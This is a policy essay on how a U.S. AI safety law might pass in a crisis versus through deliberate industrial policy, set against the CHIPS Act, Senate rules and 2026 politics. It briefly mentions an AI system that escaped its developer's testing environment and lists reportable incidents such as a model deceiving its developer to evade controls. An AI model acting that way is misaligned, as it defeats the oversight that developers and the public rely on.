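# AI legislation written in a crisis compared with deliberate industrial policy

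## Crisis law, deliberate industrial policy and the state of American AI law

A crisis law is a statute that a legislature drafts and passes within days or months of a shock, mainly in response to it. The best-known American case is the Patriot Act, which Congress passed in the weeks after the attacks of September 11, 2001. Later examples are the bank rescue of 2008 and the CARES Act, the pandemic relief law of 2020. Deliberate industrial policy is law that a legislature prepares over years to steer an industry through subsidies, conditions, standards and public investment. A recent example is the CHIPS and Science Act of 2022, which subsidises semiconductor manufacturing in the United States.

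As of December 2026, the United States has no general law on artificial intelligence. Congress may still write one slowly, or it may write one in a few weeks after mass layoffs or a disaster. In a rush, fewer people would draft the law, and they would have less time to argue over its limits. Haste would put its safety provisions most at risk. These are the legal duties and powers meant to prevent AI systems from causing serious harm.

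### Five measures

The two kinds of lawmaking differ most clearly on five measures. The table gives the pure form of each.

| Measure | Crisis law | Deliberate industrial policy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Time from first draft to signature | Days to a few months | Years |
| Who writes the text | Congressional leaders and executive officials, in a small group | Committees and their staff, after hearings and comments from industry and agencies |
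| Discretion for the executive | Wide: a broad purpose and few criteria | Narrower: the statute sets criteria, procedures and deadlines |
| How costs are paid | Borrowing, mostly, with the argument over who pays left for later | Planned spending and tax credits over several years, or duties that firms pay for themselves |
| How long the law lasts | Often a short period, after which Congress must renew it | The planned life of the programme, or indefinitely |

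Crisis law and deliberate industrial policy are the ends of a range, and few statutes fall at the same end on every row. For example, a law can pass in six weeks and stay in force for decades.

The first row is the hardest to apply, because prepared bills often pass in response to a shock. For example, the FRONTIER Act, a House bill on the most capable AI models, has three Republican and three Democratic sponsors and went to committee on July 23, 2026, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026). If an AI system caused a disaster in March 2027 and Congress passed the bill two weeks later, Congress would have acted at crisis speed after the disaster. But at least eight months, most of them calm, would have passed since the first draft. The time since the first draft is more informative, because it shows how long people had to find mistakes. The FRONTIER Act would then be a ready-drafted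 bill, meaning one that exists before the shock and that Congress can adopt with few changes.

The same bill illustrates the third row. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Representative Trahan's office describes a power for the Secretary of Commerce to suspend or restrict the development, deployment or internal use of a frontier model. (A frontier model is one of the most capable of its time; the bill sets the threshold at more than 10²⁶ computing operations in training.) The Secretary must find in writing that the model presents an imminent catastrophic risk. The Secretary can issue a provisional order sooner, on a preliminary determination, but it lapses after 45 days. A final order lapses after 90 days, and the Secretary can renew it only on a fresh finding. The developer can demand a quick hearing at which the Secretary has to justify the order, and can then go to federal court.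 Congress receives a copy of every order. A law drafted over a weekend could grant the same power in one sentence, without the required findings, time limits, hearing, court review or notice to Congress.

Safety provisions cost the government less than most of what a crisis law contains, such as relief payments and bank rescues. A duty to report incidents costs the Treasury very little, and the FRONTIER Act would require the largest developers to retain their own outside verifiers. A shortage of public money is therefore not a strong reason to strike safety provisions from a bill, though objections from the firms that would pay for them may be. Where a law gives public money to AI companies, Congress can also make safety duties a condition on aid, which a firm or state accepts in return for the money.

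On the last row, the 45-day and 90-day limits apply to individual orders, but the sponsors' summary gives no expiry date for the power to issue them. A sunset clause would end that power on a set date unless Congress renewed it.

### The main safety provisions

Six provisions recur in American proposals. One is incident reporting, which requires developers to tell the government when something has gone wrong. The FRONTIER Act's list of reportable incidents includes theft of a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained system), loss of control over a model, and cases where a model deceives its developer to get around controls in a way that raises the risk of catastrophe.

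The bill would require an annual independent audit of developers with revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion of AI spending over three years. Developers with revenue above $5 billion and AI spending above $10 billion over three years would also have to retain a licensed verifier with access to unredacted records at any time.

Requiring approval before release would go further, by barring developers from releasing a model until a public body agreed. The FRONTIER Act does not require this. An approval system would need a body roughly like the Artificial Intelligence Safety Review Office, which a Senate bill in the previous U.S. Congress proposed to oversee frontier models.

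Emergency halt powers let an official stop work on a model or stop people from using it, as in the orders described above. Whistleblower protection keeps employees from losing their jobs for reporting a danger. A June 2026 draft by two of the FRONTIER Act's sponsors included this protection for the whole industry, with no sunset clause. The forum post *Congress moves at tech pace* points out that the July bill has "not one word of it". Liability, the last of the six, makes developers pay for harm that their systems cause.

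These measures could take effect at very different speeds. A halt power is usable as soon as an official is willing to sign a finding. Incident reporting needs little more than an office to receive the reports. Audits need auditors, and the FRONTIER Act would first give a new Under Secretary of Commerce 180 days to write the rules for licensing verifiers. Courts impose liability after harm occurs, although the prospect of a lawsuit may change what a developer does beforehand. A Congress that wants to be seen acting within the month has some reason to prefer halt powers and incident reporting.

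### Where federal law stands

Members of Congress have introduced hundreds of bills that mention artificial intelligence since 2017. The Congressional Research Service counted fewer than 30 that had become law by May 2025, and nearly half of those were provisions inside spending or defense acts (*Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, 2025). The most expansive, the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020, was one division of an annual defense act and set up offices, committees and research programmes. The CHIPS and Science Act directs agencies to support AI research and technical standards. None of these laws gave an agency broad authority over how companies develop or use AI.

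A year later, the law firm Brooks Pierce still found no comprehensive federal statute in *The Evolving Federal Landscape on Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Bullis counted dozens of pending bills in September in *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch* (2026). Yet in the Senate's last week before the midterm elections, the only AI measure that looked able to pass was a "relatively toothless" one on electricity costs, News From The States reported in *'Dumbfounds us all'* (2026).

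Other authorities moved faster. The Future of Privacy Forum noted in *Frontier AI Goes Federal* that, within a few weeks in the spring of 2026, the Illinois legislature passed a bill on frontier models and the White House issued an executive order on AI security. California and New York also have frontier safety statutes. Preemption, in which federal law overrides state law, has therefore become part of the negotiations in Washington. The FRONTIER Act would bar states from adding new requirements on catastrophic risk transparency, outside auditing and incident reporting.

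The Democrats then won the midterms and will take over both chambers in January 2027. They plan bills on independent testing, liability and the electricity costs of data centers, according to Claims Journal's *Democrats Planning Flood of AI Bills When They Take Control of Congress* (2026), a Reuters report. AI safety is also an issue in the contest for Senate majority leader, where Chris Van Hollen is challenging Chuck Schumer. Van Hollen promised mandatory independent evaluation of leading AI companies. His plan combines quick law with slow law, "establishing enforceable guardrails today while developing a long-term regulatory framework", as Giella reported in *Chris Van Hollen unveils AI plan in Chuck Schumer Senate Majority Leader battle* (2026).

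The obstacle is President Trump, who can veto any such legislation and has repeatedly dismissed calls for mandatory rules. Londoño (2026), in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, concludes from this that only light regulation can pass. In ordinary times, the vote counts support that view. Senator Hickenlooper's office (2026) estimates that Democrats could hold as many as 56 Senate seats. Even then, they would need four Republicans to reach the 60 votes required to end debate on most bills. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of the votes in each chamber. If every member votes, that means 67 senators, including eleven Republicans, and 290 House members. Reconciliation, the budget procedure that lets the Senate pass tax and spending measures by simple majority, avoids the 60-vote requirement, but the president can still veto the bill.

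Two routes around the veto remain. The first is to attach a measure to a must-pass bill, such as the annual defense law, so that a president who dislikes the measure has to reject the whole bill. The second is a crisis. Ed Mills, who manages policy research at the financial firm Raymond James, told Reuters that a crisis could build enough support to overcome presidential opposition, and that the probability of legislation "is much higher than people anticipate". This is one analyst's forecast, but it is consistent with Democrats' plans. They told Reuters they want to use their committees to advance proposals, question executives and build support for action in case AI systems cause real harm. If they succeed, more drafted bills will be ready when a shock arrives.

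### Jobs at the end of 2026

AI has not displaced workers on a mass scale. Unemployment was 4.0 percent in November 2026, down from 4.5 percent a year earlier, and the number of unemployed people fell from 7.8 million to 6.9 million, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *The Employment Situation* (2026). One worker-support bill now in the Senate would extend benefits to 52 weeks once unemployment reached 8.5 percent, more than twice the present rate.

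Employers cut a net 6,000 jobs in November, after adding an average of 67,000 a month over the previous year. About 120,000 fewer people were in work than twelve months before. Unemployment fell anyway because the labour force, which counts only people who have a job or are looking for one, shrank by about a million. These figures do not show that AI was the cause, and retirements or lower immigration could produce the same pattern. But they do show that the unemployment rate can improve while employment does not, which makes the rate an unreliable warning of job losses.

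There is little evidence on how much AI contributes to job losses. At a Senate hearing in July, covered in Roll Call's *Lawmakers want better data on AI's workforce impacts* (2026), Liya Palagashvili of the Mercatus Center, a think tank at George Mason University, testified that early evidence "does not yet show broad AI-driven employment loss". For young workers in the most exposed fields, she found the data more consistent with slower hiring than with layoffs, and she added that some of the slowdown may have begun before the major generative models came out. The monthly jobs report does not count how many people use AI at work. Senators Jim Banks and John Hickenlooper want to add questions on this to federal surveys and to make employers disclose when AI was a factor in a mass layoff. Until such data exist, Congress could end up legislating on AI job losses without knowing how many there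 are.

The public is more worried about AI's effect on workers than the data so far support. Blake reported in *Unemployment benefits would get boost under new bill linked to AI fears* (2026) that nearly 80 percent of Americans in an October poll thought it extremely or very important to protect workers in the age of AI.

### Three different shocks

"An AI crisis" could mean at least three things, and they would push Congress in different directions.

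Mass job loss would probably build up over months and appear in statistics, some of them ambiguous. The obvious remedy is money, much of it through unemployment insurance, the joint federal and state system that pays weekly benefits to people who lose their jobs. Safety provisions, such as audits of frontier models, do not address job loss, so a safety provision would need some other reason to be in the bill, or a sponsor whose vote the leaders needed.

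A dangerous AI incident is sudden by comparison, and it can usually be traced to a particular developer. The safety provisions are the remedy for such incidents. When the FRONTIER Act's sponsors introduced it in July, Representative Erin Houchin, in a statement published by Representative Trahan's office, cited an advanced AI system that had broken out of its developer's testing environment that same week. The escape was far smaller than the catastrophes the bill addresses, which involve at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. It gave the sponsors an argument for the bill, but the bill was still in committee in September.

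The third shock is a crash in AI investment. Technology shares lost $2.5 trillion in the days after the midterms, according to *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* (Smith et al., 2026). Reuters attributed the selling partly to fear that the new Congress would slow AI development and partly to doubt that the huge spending on data centers would pay off. A crash in investment would go further than this sell-off, with companies abandoning construction and lenders going unpaid. AI companies would then ask for help, and they could readily argue that they cannot afford safety duties for now. They would also be in a weak position to refuse conditions on aid. It is hard to guess whether that argument or their weak bargaining position would influence Congress more.

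The shocks can also overlap. A serious incident could frighten investors, and a crash would eliminate jobs well beyond the AI companies. Legislators would then have some choice over which problem their bill addressed. That choice matters because the six safety provisions fit the three shocks unevenly. Incident reporting, for example, is easy to ask for after an incident but would be odd in an unemployment bill. Which of the six would still be in the bill when it was signed, after each kind of shock?

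## How a shock becomes a law, and why many shocks do not

Many shocks do not produce a crisis bill from which a safety provision could be struck. For a shock to lead to a law, members of Congress must first treat the event as a problem for the federal government. They then have to agree on a remedy, find a procedure that gets it through the Senate, and either win the president's signature or override a veto. Political scientists have three well-known explanations, based on quite different evidence, of why this process usually stalls and occasionally succeeds.

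### Kingdon, Birkland, and Baumgartner and Jones

John Kingdon, an American political scientist, argued in 1984 that a major policy change needs three things at once: a problem that has officials' attention, a worked-out policy that could address it, and a political mood in which they want to act. These develop separately and at different speeds. *Kingdon's Multiple Streams Approach* (Cairney and Jones, 2016) explains that attention can jump quickly to a new problem, while a workable policy takes a long time because one specialist proposes it and others revise it until it becomes acceptable. Some advocates therefore prepare a policy first and wait for a problem to attach it to. The drug-safety bill already before Congress when thalidomide became a scandal in 1962 fits this pattern well. By Kingdon's account, the sponsors of the FRONTIER Act have already done the slow part, which is developing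 a policy.

Kingdon drew on 247 interviews from the late 1970s with people in and around the federal government who worked on health and transport. Hundreds of researchers have since applied his framework elsewhere, though often loosely. DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis, in *Multiple Streams and Policy Ambiguity*, found 3,459 articles citing the framework between 2014 and 2022, of which only 334 went beyond a passing reference. The framework is also hard to refute, because a researcher who knows that a law passed can nearly always find a problem, a policy and a favourable mood shortly beforehand. It is more useful for identifying what a bill still lacks than for predicting whether it will pass.

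Thomas Birkland studied the first of Kingdon's ingredients, the moment when a problem gets attention. His potential "focusing event" is sudden and fairly rare. It does harm or points to future harm, the harm falls on a particular place or community, and officials and the public learn of it at about the same time. He calls it "potential" because nobody can tell beforehand how much an event will change. *After Disaster* draws its evidence from earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents. According to the Scholars Strategy Network's *Thomas A. Birkland*, news coverage and the extent of the damage were associated with greater attention to the problem, but the politics that followed differed substantially from one field to another. Later research, reviewed in *During Disaster* (DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues, 2021), suggests that a single event seldom opens the way to a new law and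 that repeated experience of the same problem does so more often.

Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones studied the whole record of policy change rather than just disasters. Their theory, punctuated equilibrium, holds that policies stay nearly the same for long periods and then change abruptly. *Discrediting the Status Quo* (Baumgartner 2012) reports almost 4,000 yearly changes across about sixty categories of federal spending from 1947 to 2008. The vast majority fell between a 5 percent cut and a 15 percent increase, but a surprising number were very large, including some increases of 150 percent or more. The explanation is that officials can attend to only a few issues at once and leave the rest alone until a failure discredits the existing policy so badly that its supporters can no longer defend it.

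These are the most reliable numbers of the three, but they measure spending, and a duty such as incident reporting would barely show up in a budget. They also can't be used to predict which shock will cause the next jump.

The theories also disagree about how closely a crisis law will resemble the bills already pending, which matters for AI. Kingdon argues that specialists have to wear down the objections to a policy before Congress will adopt it, so a crisis law should look much like those bills. Baumgartner and Jones allow that, after a bad enough failure, a committee or agency with no stake in the old policy may take up an idea that specialists have never refined.

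A shock draws political attention more easily than it produces a law. *Punctuated Equilibrium in Comparative Perspective* (Baumgartner, Breunig and colleagues, 2009) found that in the United States, Belgium and Denmark, resistance to change grows at later stages of policymaking. In Congress, a committee chair can call a hearing within days of a disaster, but a statute must pass both chambers and usually needs the president's signature. That may be one reason the alarm over AI in September 2026 had produced no federal safety law by early December.

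### Sandy Hook and Equifax

In December 2012 a gunman killed 20 children and six adults at Sandy Hook Elementary School in Connecticut. The country was paying attention, and a policy was available. Joe Manchin, a Democrat, and Pat Toomey, a Republican, proposed an amendment to extend background checks to sales at gun shows and online. In April 2013 it won 54 votes in the Senate, six short of the 60 it needed. In Kingdon's terms, the political mood was missing, at least among the senators whose votes the amendment still needed.

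DeLeo and colleagues note that school shootings generally attract attention without changing policy. On a bitterly contested issue, more attention gives each side a reason to push its own version of the problem harder. Congress did pass a narrower gun law in June 2022, a month after the school shooting in Uvalde, Texas. That fits the finding about repeated experience, although the experience took nearly ten years to accumulate.

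The Equifax breach failed to produce a general data-security law for a different reason. In September 2017 the credit bureau disclosed that hackers had taken personal data on what turned out to be about 147 million Americans. Hardly anyone defended the company, but members of Congress had already argued for more than a decade over whether a national standard should override state laws, a dispute much like the present one over AI. Congress did adopt one small remedy in May 2018, when a law meant mainly to loosen bank regulation also required credit bureaus to let people freeze their credit files for free.

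The Equifax breach seems a better guide to AI safety provisions than the gun debate. Few politicians oppose preventing catastrophes, so a long dispute over whether federal law should preempt state law is more likely than open resistance on the scale seen over guns. The free credit freeze that followed the breach was narrow, easy to explain and cheap for the government, and it passed because it could be included in another bill that was already moving through Congress.

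### Three routes through the Senate

The fastest route is unanimous consent, under which the Senate passes a bill without a recorded vote as long as no senator objects. Congress used it in the summer of 2020 to extend the deadline for pandemic loans to small businesses. The bill was introduced on June 30 and became law on July 4, according to the list of pandemic statutes that DeLeo and colleagues compiled. This route suits extensions and payments that nobody wants to oppose in public. A new duty on AI companies could pass this way only if no senator would object on the companies' behalf.

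A must-pass bill can include provisions on almost any subject, which is how the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act became law. But such a bill still needs 60 votes to end debate, and the leaders who assemble it will usually drop any provision that puts those votes at risk. An AI safety provision therefore has to be acceptable to people whose main concern is the defense budget.

Reconciliation avoids the 60-vote requirement because debate ends after 20 hours, but the content has to be budgetary. The Byrd rule lets any senator object to a provision that is "extraneous". According to Legislative Procedure's *What the Byrd Rule Actually Does*, a provision is extraneous if, for example, it has no budgetary effect, falls outside the jurisdiction of the committee that wrote it, or raises the deficit beyond the years that the budget covers. If the presiding officer upholds the objection,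 the provision comes out unless 60 senators vote to keep it, and the rest of the bill goes forward. *The Senate's Byrd Rule* (Gorman, 2025) explains that the rule applies even to the final version that negotiators from both chambers agree on.

The hardest test concerns provisions that do affect the budget. Gould (2024) calls the rule's most important part "brief and somewhat cryptic". That part excludes a provision whose effect on spending or revenue is "merely incidental" to its other purposes. Even a provision with a large effect can fail this test. In 2021 the Congressional Budget Office estimated that a $15 minimum wage would add $54 billion to the deficit over ten years, but the Senate parliamentarian, who advises on the rules, concluded that it did not belong in a reconciliation bill.

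Congress can use reconciliation to fund an agency far more easily than to order people to do something, as two Republican plans from 2026 show. Senators wanted to use it for roughly $72 billion of immigration enforcement. The R Street Institute's *Limits of Budget Reconciliation Under the Byrd Rule's "Merely Incidental" Test* explains that the procedure can fund agencies that normally depend on annual spending bills, if Congress structures the money as mandatory spending. An article on ArcaMax pointed out that a bill requiring proof of citizenship from people registering to vote was much harder to fit into reconciliation because it was fundamentally a policy measure.

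Reconciliation is also slow for an emergency. Congress has to adopt a budget resolution before it can start. *The Reconciliation Process* (Gorman, 2025) lists 23 reconciliation laws since 1980, which took between 28 and 385 days to go from resolution to enactment, with an average of 152. Once the resolution is in place, a determined majority could pass a crisis law this way in about a month, but five months would be more typical.

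### The 2025 moratorium on state AI laws

Congress has already tried to pass a major AI measure through reconciliation. In 2025 House Republicans put a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation into their main budget bill, the One Big Beautiful Bill. A flat ban on state laws has little effect on federal spending or revenue, so it was vulnerable to a Byrd rule challenge once it reached the Senate.

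The Senate Commerce Committee, chaired by Ted Cruz, rewrote the ban as a condition on federal money. The June 5 text tied the ten-year ban to $500 million of new funding for a programme that pays states to extend broadband, according to Reason's *Senate Votes 99–1 To Remove AI Moratorium from 'Big, Beautiful Bill'*. This helped because the Byrd rule treats a change to the terms of federal funding as budgetary if it alters how much the government spends. The parliamentarian allowed the new version.

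Senators then disagreed about how much money the condition covered. Maria Cantwell, the Senate Commerce Committee's senior Democrat, argued that a later draft put $42 billion at risk, nearly the whole broadband programme, unless states gave up enforcing their AI laws (*Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote*). Neenan (2025) likewise described the provision as tied to the $42.45 billion programme. States can easily decline new money that comes with a condition, but a condition on money they were already counting on is much closer to an order.

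The moratorium got past the Byrd rule, but a majority of Republican governors opposed it, according to PBS's *Senate pulls AI regulatory ban from GOP bill after complaints from states*. Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, discussed a compromise with Cruz and then backed out. That version would have lasted five years and kept the link to broadband funds, Mintz's *Senate Strikes 10-Year AI State Law Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill* (2025) reported. Blackburn objected that its language could still let large technology companies "exploit kids, creators, and conservatives". On July 1, the Senate removed the moratorium by 99 votes to 1 during a 27-hour series of votes, according to Inside Privacy's *Senate Nixes State AI Enforcement Moratorium, For Now*.

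That margin exaggerates the opposition. Cruz voted to remove his own provision, as MeriTalk's *Senate Overwhelmingly Strikes AI Regulation Moratorium From Bill* reported, and only Thom Tillis of North Carolina voted to keep it. Republicans held 53 seats and the Democrats were united, so four Republican defections were enough. The Markup's *State AI regulations safe after Senate strips moratorium from big beautiful bill* (2025) also attributes the defeat to a small rebellion inside a slim majority. Once the provision was going to lose, the other Republicans had little reason to defend it. Cruz was still interested in a moratorium that autumn, according to Roll Call's *AI rush prompts raft of guardrail proposals*. Republican leaders later tried to add one to the annual defense bill but dropped that attempt too.

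The same rule would shape a relief bill after mass layoffs. If Congress wrote incident reporting or a halt power as a plain command, the provision would barely change federal spending or revenue, so a senator could have it struck out. Low cost to the Treasury, which helps safety provisions elsewhere, would count against them here. A reconciliation bill could impose safety duties only as conditions on money. It could, for example, require a developer that takes a federal loan to accept an annual audit. The bill could also fund the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department body that evaluates AI models, but it could not order developers to submit their models to CAISI.

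Attaching conditions to federal money also has limits. If a small grant came with a long regulatory code, critics could object that the money is incidental to the rules. Companies can also turn the money down, and the richest developers are the most likely to do so. Most importantly, the money has to go to someone who can carry out the duty. After a crash in AI investment, it might, because developers might be asking for loans. After mass layoffs, most of the money would go to workers and state unemployment offices, which could not carry out duties meant for frontier AI developers. Congress could in principle reverse the moratorium's design and pay states that do require incident reporting, but the Supreme Court expects a condition on a state to relate to the purpose of the money. It would be hard to argue that a requirement to report stolen model weights relates to the purpose of unemployment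 benefits.

### Is job loss a focusing event?

Mass job loss only partly fits Birkland's definition. It would be harmful and rare, and it might fall mainly on a few occupations. But it would build up slowly, so employers and some officials would see it before the public did. People would also disagree about the cause. A company that cuts staff after buying AI systems may be doing so because of AI, high interest rates or earlier over-hiring, and its own announcement is not reliable evidence of the reason.

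The pandemic is a useful comparison because it too arrived over weeks. DeLeo and colleagues compared mentions of new diseases in the Congressional Record, the transcript of debates in Congress, with case numbers over 103 quarters from 1995. COVID-19 had a larger effect than any earlier outbreak in the study, although it was neither sudden nor confined to one place. They conclude that statistics that worsen fast enough can work like a focusing event. Public attention seemed to follow milestones, such as the first 100,000 deaths, more than the daily count. The equivalent for jobs might be the first month with unemployment above 6 percent, or one large employer dismissing 50,000 people and saying AI was the reason.

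Slow and sudden shocks also tend to produce different laws. When a problem builds gradually, officials have time to prepare, and they usually make modest adjustments to existing programmes. A sudden, short event gets intense attention, but only briefly. A crisis that grows quickly and then lasts, as COVID-19 did, gives Congress several chances to act, but the early laws focus on relief. The eleven pandemic laws Congress passed between March and August 2020 paid for economic support, testing and care, or loosened the rules of existing programmes. None tried to prevent the next pandemic. Congress passed a broader preparedness law, the PREVENT Pandemics Act, in December 2022 as part of an annual spending bill. On that precedent, the first law after a wave of AI layoffs would contain little about safety, and a later must-pass bill would be a better opportunity for safety measures.

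### Hall's two-point threshold

The political scientist Andrew Hall thinks the real political reaction to AI has not begun. *The Politics of Jobless Prosperity* (Hall 2026) distinguishes anxiety about AI from backlash, which it defines as concrete demands for punitive policies. Hall wrote in May that AI was not among the twenty issues Americans cared about most, and that state bills on AI and work were modest. Hall predicts that backlash will start if unemployment rises by at least two percentage points and the public has a clear story blaming AI.

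The figure comes from election research. A one-point rise in unemployment is associated with a loss of about one point in vote share for the president's party, so two points would have been enough to reverse the 2024 result. Hall calls the threshold arbitrary and speculative. The estimates also come from ordinary downturns, in which output falls along with jobs, whereas AI could eliminate jobs while the economy grows.

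American history supports the second condition more than the first. Unemployment rose by more than two percentage points between 2000 and mid-2003, while factories were cutting jobs partly because of Chinese competition. But without agreement on what to blame, the rise did not lead Congress to pass a crisis law against trade with China. There was also a recession to blame, and economists established the scale of the trade losses only years later.

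Relief does not have to wait for the threshold. When President Trump signed the CARES Act on March 27, 2020, the latest published unemployment rate was still 3.5 percent. Congress was reacting to closed businesses and a record number of new benefit claims. This does not contradict Hall, who predicts punitive demands rather than relief payments. So the two could arrive at different times and in different bills.

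The national unemployment rate may also be the wrong measure to watch. Hall cites research finding that voters judge the economy by how people like themselves are doing. If so, heavy job losses among programmers or customer service staff could change votes well before the national rate rose by two points. The rate can also fall while employment shrinks, as it did in 2026. Hall's threshold would be 6 percent, two points above November's 4.0 percent. Economists surveyed by the Forecasting Research Institute expected that rate in 2030 if AI advanced rapidly, along with a larger fall in the share of people working or looking for work. Much of the damage could therefore happen before the threshold was reached.

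If the backlash comes, Hall expects demands for bans on AI in particular sectors, a requirement that workers consent to automation, and far heavier taxes on AI companies. None of these is a safety provision in the sense used here. The taxes could pass through reconciliation with a simple majority, while the bans and the consent rule would probably need 60 votes.

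## How deliberate industrial policy is written: the CHIPS and Science Act

Congress took 26 months to turn the first CHIPS bill into a funded law, and the Commerce Department took another 25 to make the first final award. A crisis law has to work much faster. The slow pace of the CHIPS Act left time for detailed conditions, so the act is a good standard for judging what a hurried AI law would lack. It has also been through a change of president, so it can be used to check whether a carefully prepared law lasts.

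### From the first bill to the money

Senators John Cornyn, a Republican, and Mark Warner, a Democrat, introduced the CHIPS for America Act with four colleagues on June 10, 2020, according to CSET, a research center at Georgetown University. The bill offered chipmakers a 40 percent tax credit on their investment. It also included research programmes from the start, and AIP's *Creating Helpful Incentives to Produce Semiconductors (CHIPS) for America Act* lists billions of dollars for federal science agencies and a National Semiconductor Technology Center to develop prototypes. Another $10 billion, raised from tariffs, would have matched subsidies from states and cities.

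Less than seven months later, Congress put parts of this and similar bills into the must-pass annual defense act, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Semiconductors, CHIPS for America, and Appropriations*. President Trump vetoed the act over unrelated matters, including the names of military bases, and Congress overrode the veto on January 1, 2021. The chip programme was now law, but Congress had only authorized it, setting up the programme and its rules without providing any money.

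That text, reproduced in the United States Code's *Creating Helpful Incentives to Produce Semiconductors for America* (2021), already contained most of the conditions. An applicant needed an offer of support from a state or local government, commitments to train workers, and a plan to run the plant without further federal aid. Companies controlled by certain foreign governments could not apply. The Secretary of Commerce had to set target dates for every major project and progressively recover the money from companies that missed them. A company that knowingly worked with a "foreign entity of concern" on sensitive technology would have to repay everything.

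Congress added few safeguards over the next nineteen months. Orrick's *CHIPS Act What Companies Need to Know* (2022) explains the main one, which requires a recipient to repay its full grant if it makes a significant deal within ten years to expand chip manufacturing in China or another country of concern. Congress also opened the programme to makers of materials and equipment. The amendment notes in the United States Code's *Semiconductor incentives* record a smaller change: Congress deleted the word "major" from the rule on target dates, so the rule now covers every award.

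Congress spent most of the remaining time working out the funding and gathering votes. The Senate passed a much larger competition bill by 68 to 32 in June 2021, and the House passed its own version in February 2022, according to doc.surf's *CHIPS and Science Act*. The chambers could not agree on the rest of those bills, and a narrower bill passed the Senate by 64 to 33 on July 27, 2022. It gave the Commerce Department $39 billion for factories and $11 billion for research, and it set a tax credit of 25 percent rather than 40. President Biden signed it on August 9.

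The CHIPS and Science Act is the usual American example of deliberate industrial policy, but Congress funded the already drafted bill partly because of a chip shortage. Chips were scarce from 2020 through 2023, which hurt carmakers and medical equipment companies, according to *Semiconductors* (2025), an audit by the US Government Accountability Office. The American share of world chipmaking capacity had already fallen from 37 percent in 1990 to about 10 percent in 2022, but that long decline had not produced a subsidy law. The Congressional Research Service's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2023) adds that supply disruptions during the pandemic strengthened existing worries about dependence on East Asia. We can't know whether the bill would have passed without the shortage, but it got only four votes more than the 60 it needed to end debate, so the shortage may well have been decisive.

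### What the Commerce Department added

The Commerce Department's first funding rules, published in February 2023, included several conditions that Congress had not written. One required companies seeking more than $150 million to submit a child care plan for their workers, according to Child Care Aware of America's *Department of Commerce Releases CHIPS Act Child Care Planning Guide* (2023). The White House (2023) called this "a novel requirement". The statute required commitments to invest in workers, and gave training and jobs for disadvantaged people as examples.

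Companies that received more than $150 million also had to share unexpectedly high returns with the government, according to ITPro's *Chipmakers receiving CHIPS Act funding ordered to share profits with US government*. The Commerce Department did not expect to collect much. Companies seeking large grants have a reason to understate their future profits, because less profitable projects appear to need more help. Profit sharing makes that risky, since a company loses part of whatever it earns far above its own forecast. Commerce obtained such agreements for 27 of the first 40 projects. GAO found that the median project would have to earn $7.7 billion before sharing began, and would then typically pay 22 percent.

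Congress barred companies from spending CHIPS money on stock buybacks or dividends. Commerce built on that rule by scoring applicants on whether they would refrain from all buybacks for five years, according to Fox Business' *Biden admin tells companies seeking CHIPS funding to avoid stock buybacks*.

Even the conditions in the statute needed more detailed rules. Orrick noted in August 2022 that companies could not tell how the technology rule would operate until Commerce issued guidance. The Department of Commerce's *Preventing the Improper Use of CHIPS Act Funding* (2023), the final rule on technology sharing and foreign expansion, came out in September 2023, thirteen months after the act was signed. An AI law that ordered "independent audits" but left a department to define an audit would cause the same kind of delay.

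### How a condition on aid works

Companies submitted 103 applications for the first 40 projects. Officials scored them on six criteria, giving the most weight to economic and national security. They checked the companies' claims through site visits, interviews with likely customers and outside consultants. Promising applicants then signed nonbinding preliminary terms and, after further review, negotiated final awards with the officials.

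The final award lists milestones, such as finishing a building, installing equipment or reaching a minimum output. The first 40 projects had 161 milestones in total. The company spends its own money first, and Commerce reimburses it after checking proof that it has reached the milestone. The awards and funding rules set up this staged payment. The 2021 statute required only target dates and the recovery of funds if a project was late.

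GAO's *Semiconductors* (2026), the second audit, explains that three kinds of date determine what happens to a late company. There is no penalty for missing the anticipated date, but a company that misses the due date loses the payment for that milestone. If the whole project is unfinished by the clawback date, the government may demand back the money it has already paid. A late company therefore loses future payments before it has to return any money, which helps the government because withholding a payment is much easier than recovering one.

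Commerce has not yet had to use its power to recover money for delays under these milestone schedules. As of April 2026, no company had missed a milestone's due date. The 2021 law requires GAO to review the programme every two years for ten years.

The government could lend to an AI developer in the same way, requiring a safety audit before each payment. It would need time and staff who could judge the evidence. The bank rescue of 2008 and the CARES Act also attached conditions to aid, but that money had to go out within weeks. A slow process can also delay investment. TSMC, the Taiwanese chipmaker, gave uncertainty about its CHIPS award as one reason for delaying its second Arizona factory by at least a year, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Semiconductor Fabrication Facilities Funded by the CHIPS Act* (2026).

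### What the money has built

By July 2026, Commerce had made awards to 24 companies for 49 projects. It had paid out $13.1 billion by April, about 42 percent of the grant money it had awarded by then. But $7.9 billion of that went to Intel, largely under terms that no longer required it to reach milestones. The other companies had received roughly $5.2 billion in total, nearly four years after the act was signed.

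Eleven companies had completed 24 milestones between them. Another 125 were still in progress, nine of them behind schedule. In June 2025, Commerce certified the first project as complete, a TSMC factory in Phoenix with an award of $2.9 billion. TSMC had begun building it before the act passed.

That makes the factory weak evidence that the subsidy caused the investment, though companies may have started early because they expected a subsidy. The Congressional Research Service cites a 2026 National Bureau of Economic Research working paper, which found that chip companies had begun hiring in anticipation of the money by June 2021, when the Senate passed its first bill. Commerce expects the projects to raise the American share of the most advanced logic chip manufacturing from zero in 2022 to 20 percent by 2030. It is too early to check that forecast, and the last milestones are set for 2033.

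The Department of Commerce is still making awards. In November 2026 it signed one for up to $38 million with the company Diraq, according to NIST's *Department of Commerce Announces Finalization of CHIPS R&D Award with Diraq* (2026).

### Intel's grants become shares

In March 2025 President Trump told Congress to get rid of the CHIPS Act. Congress did not repeal it, so the administration changed the awards instead.

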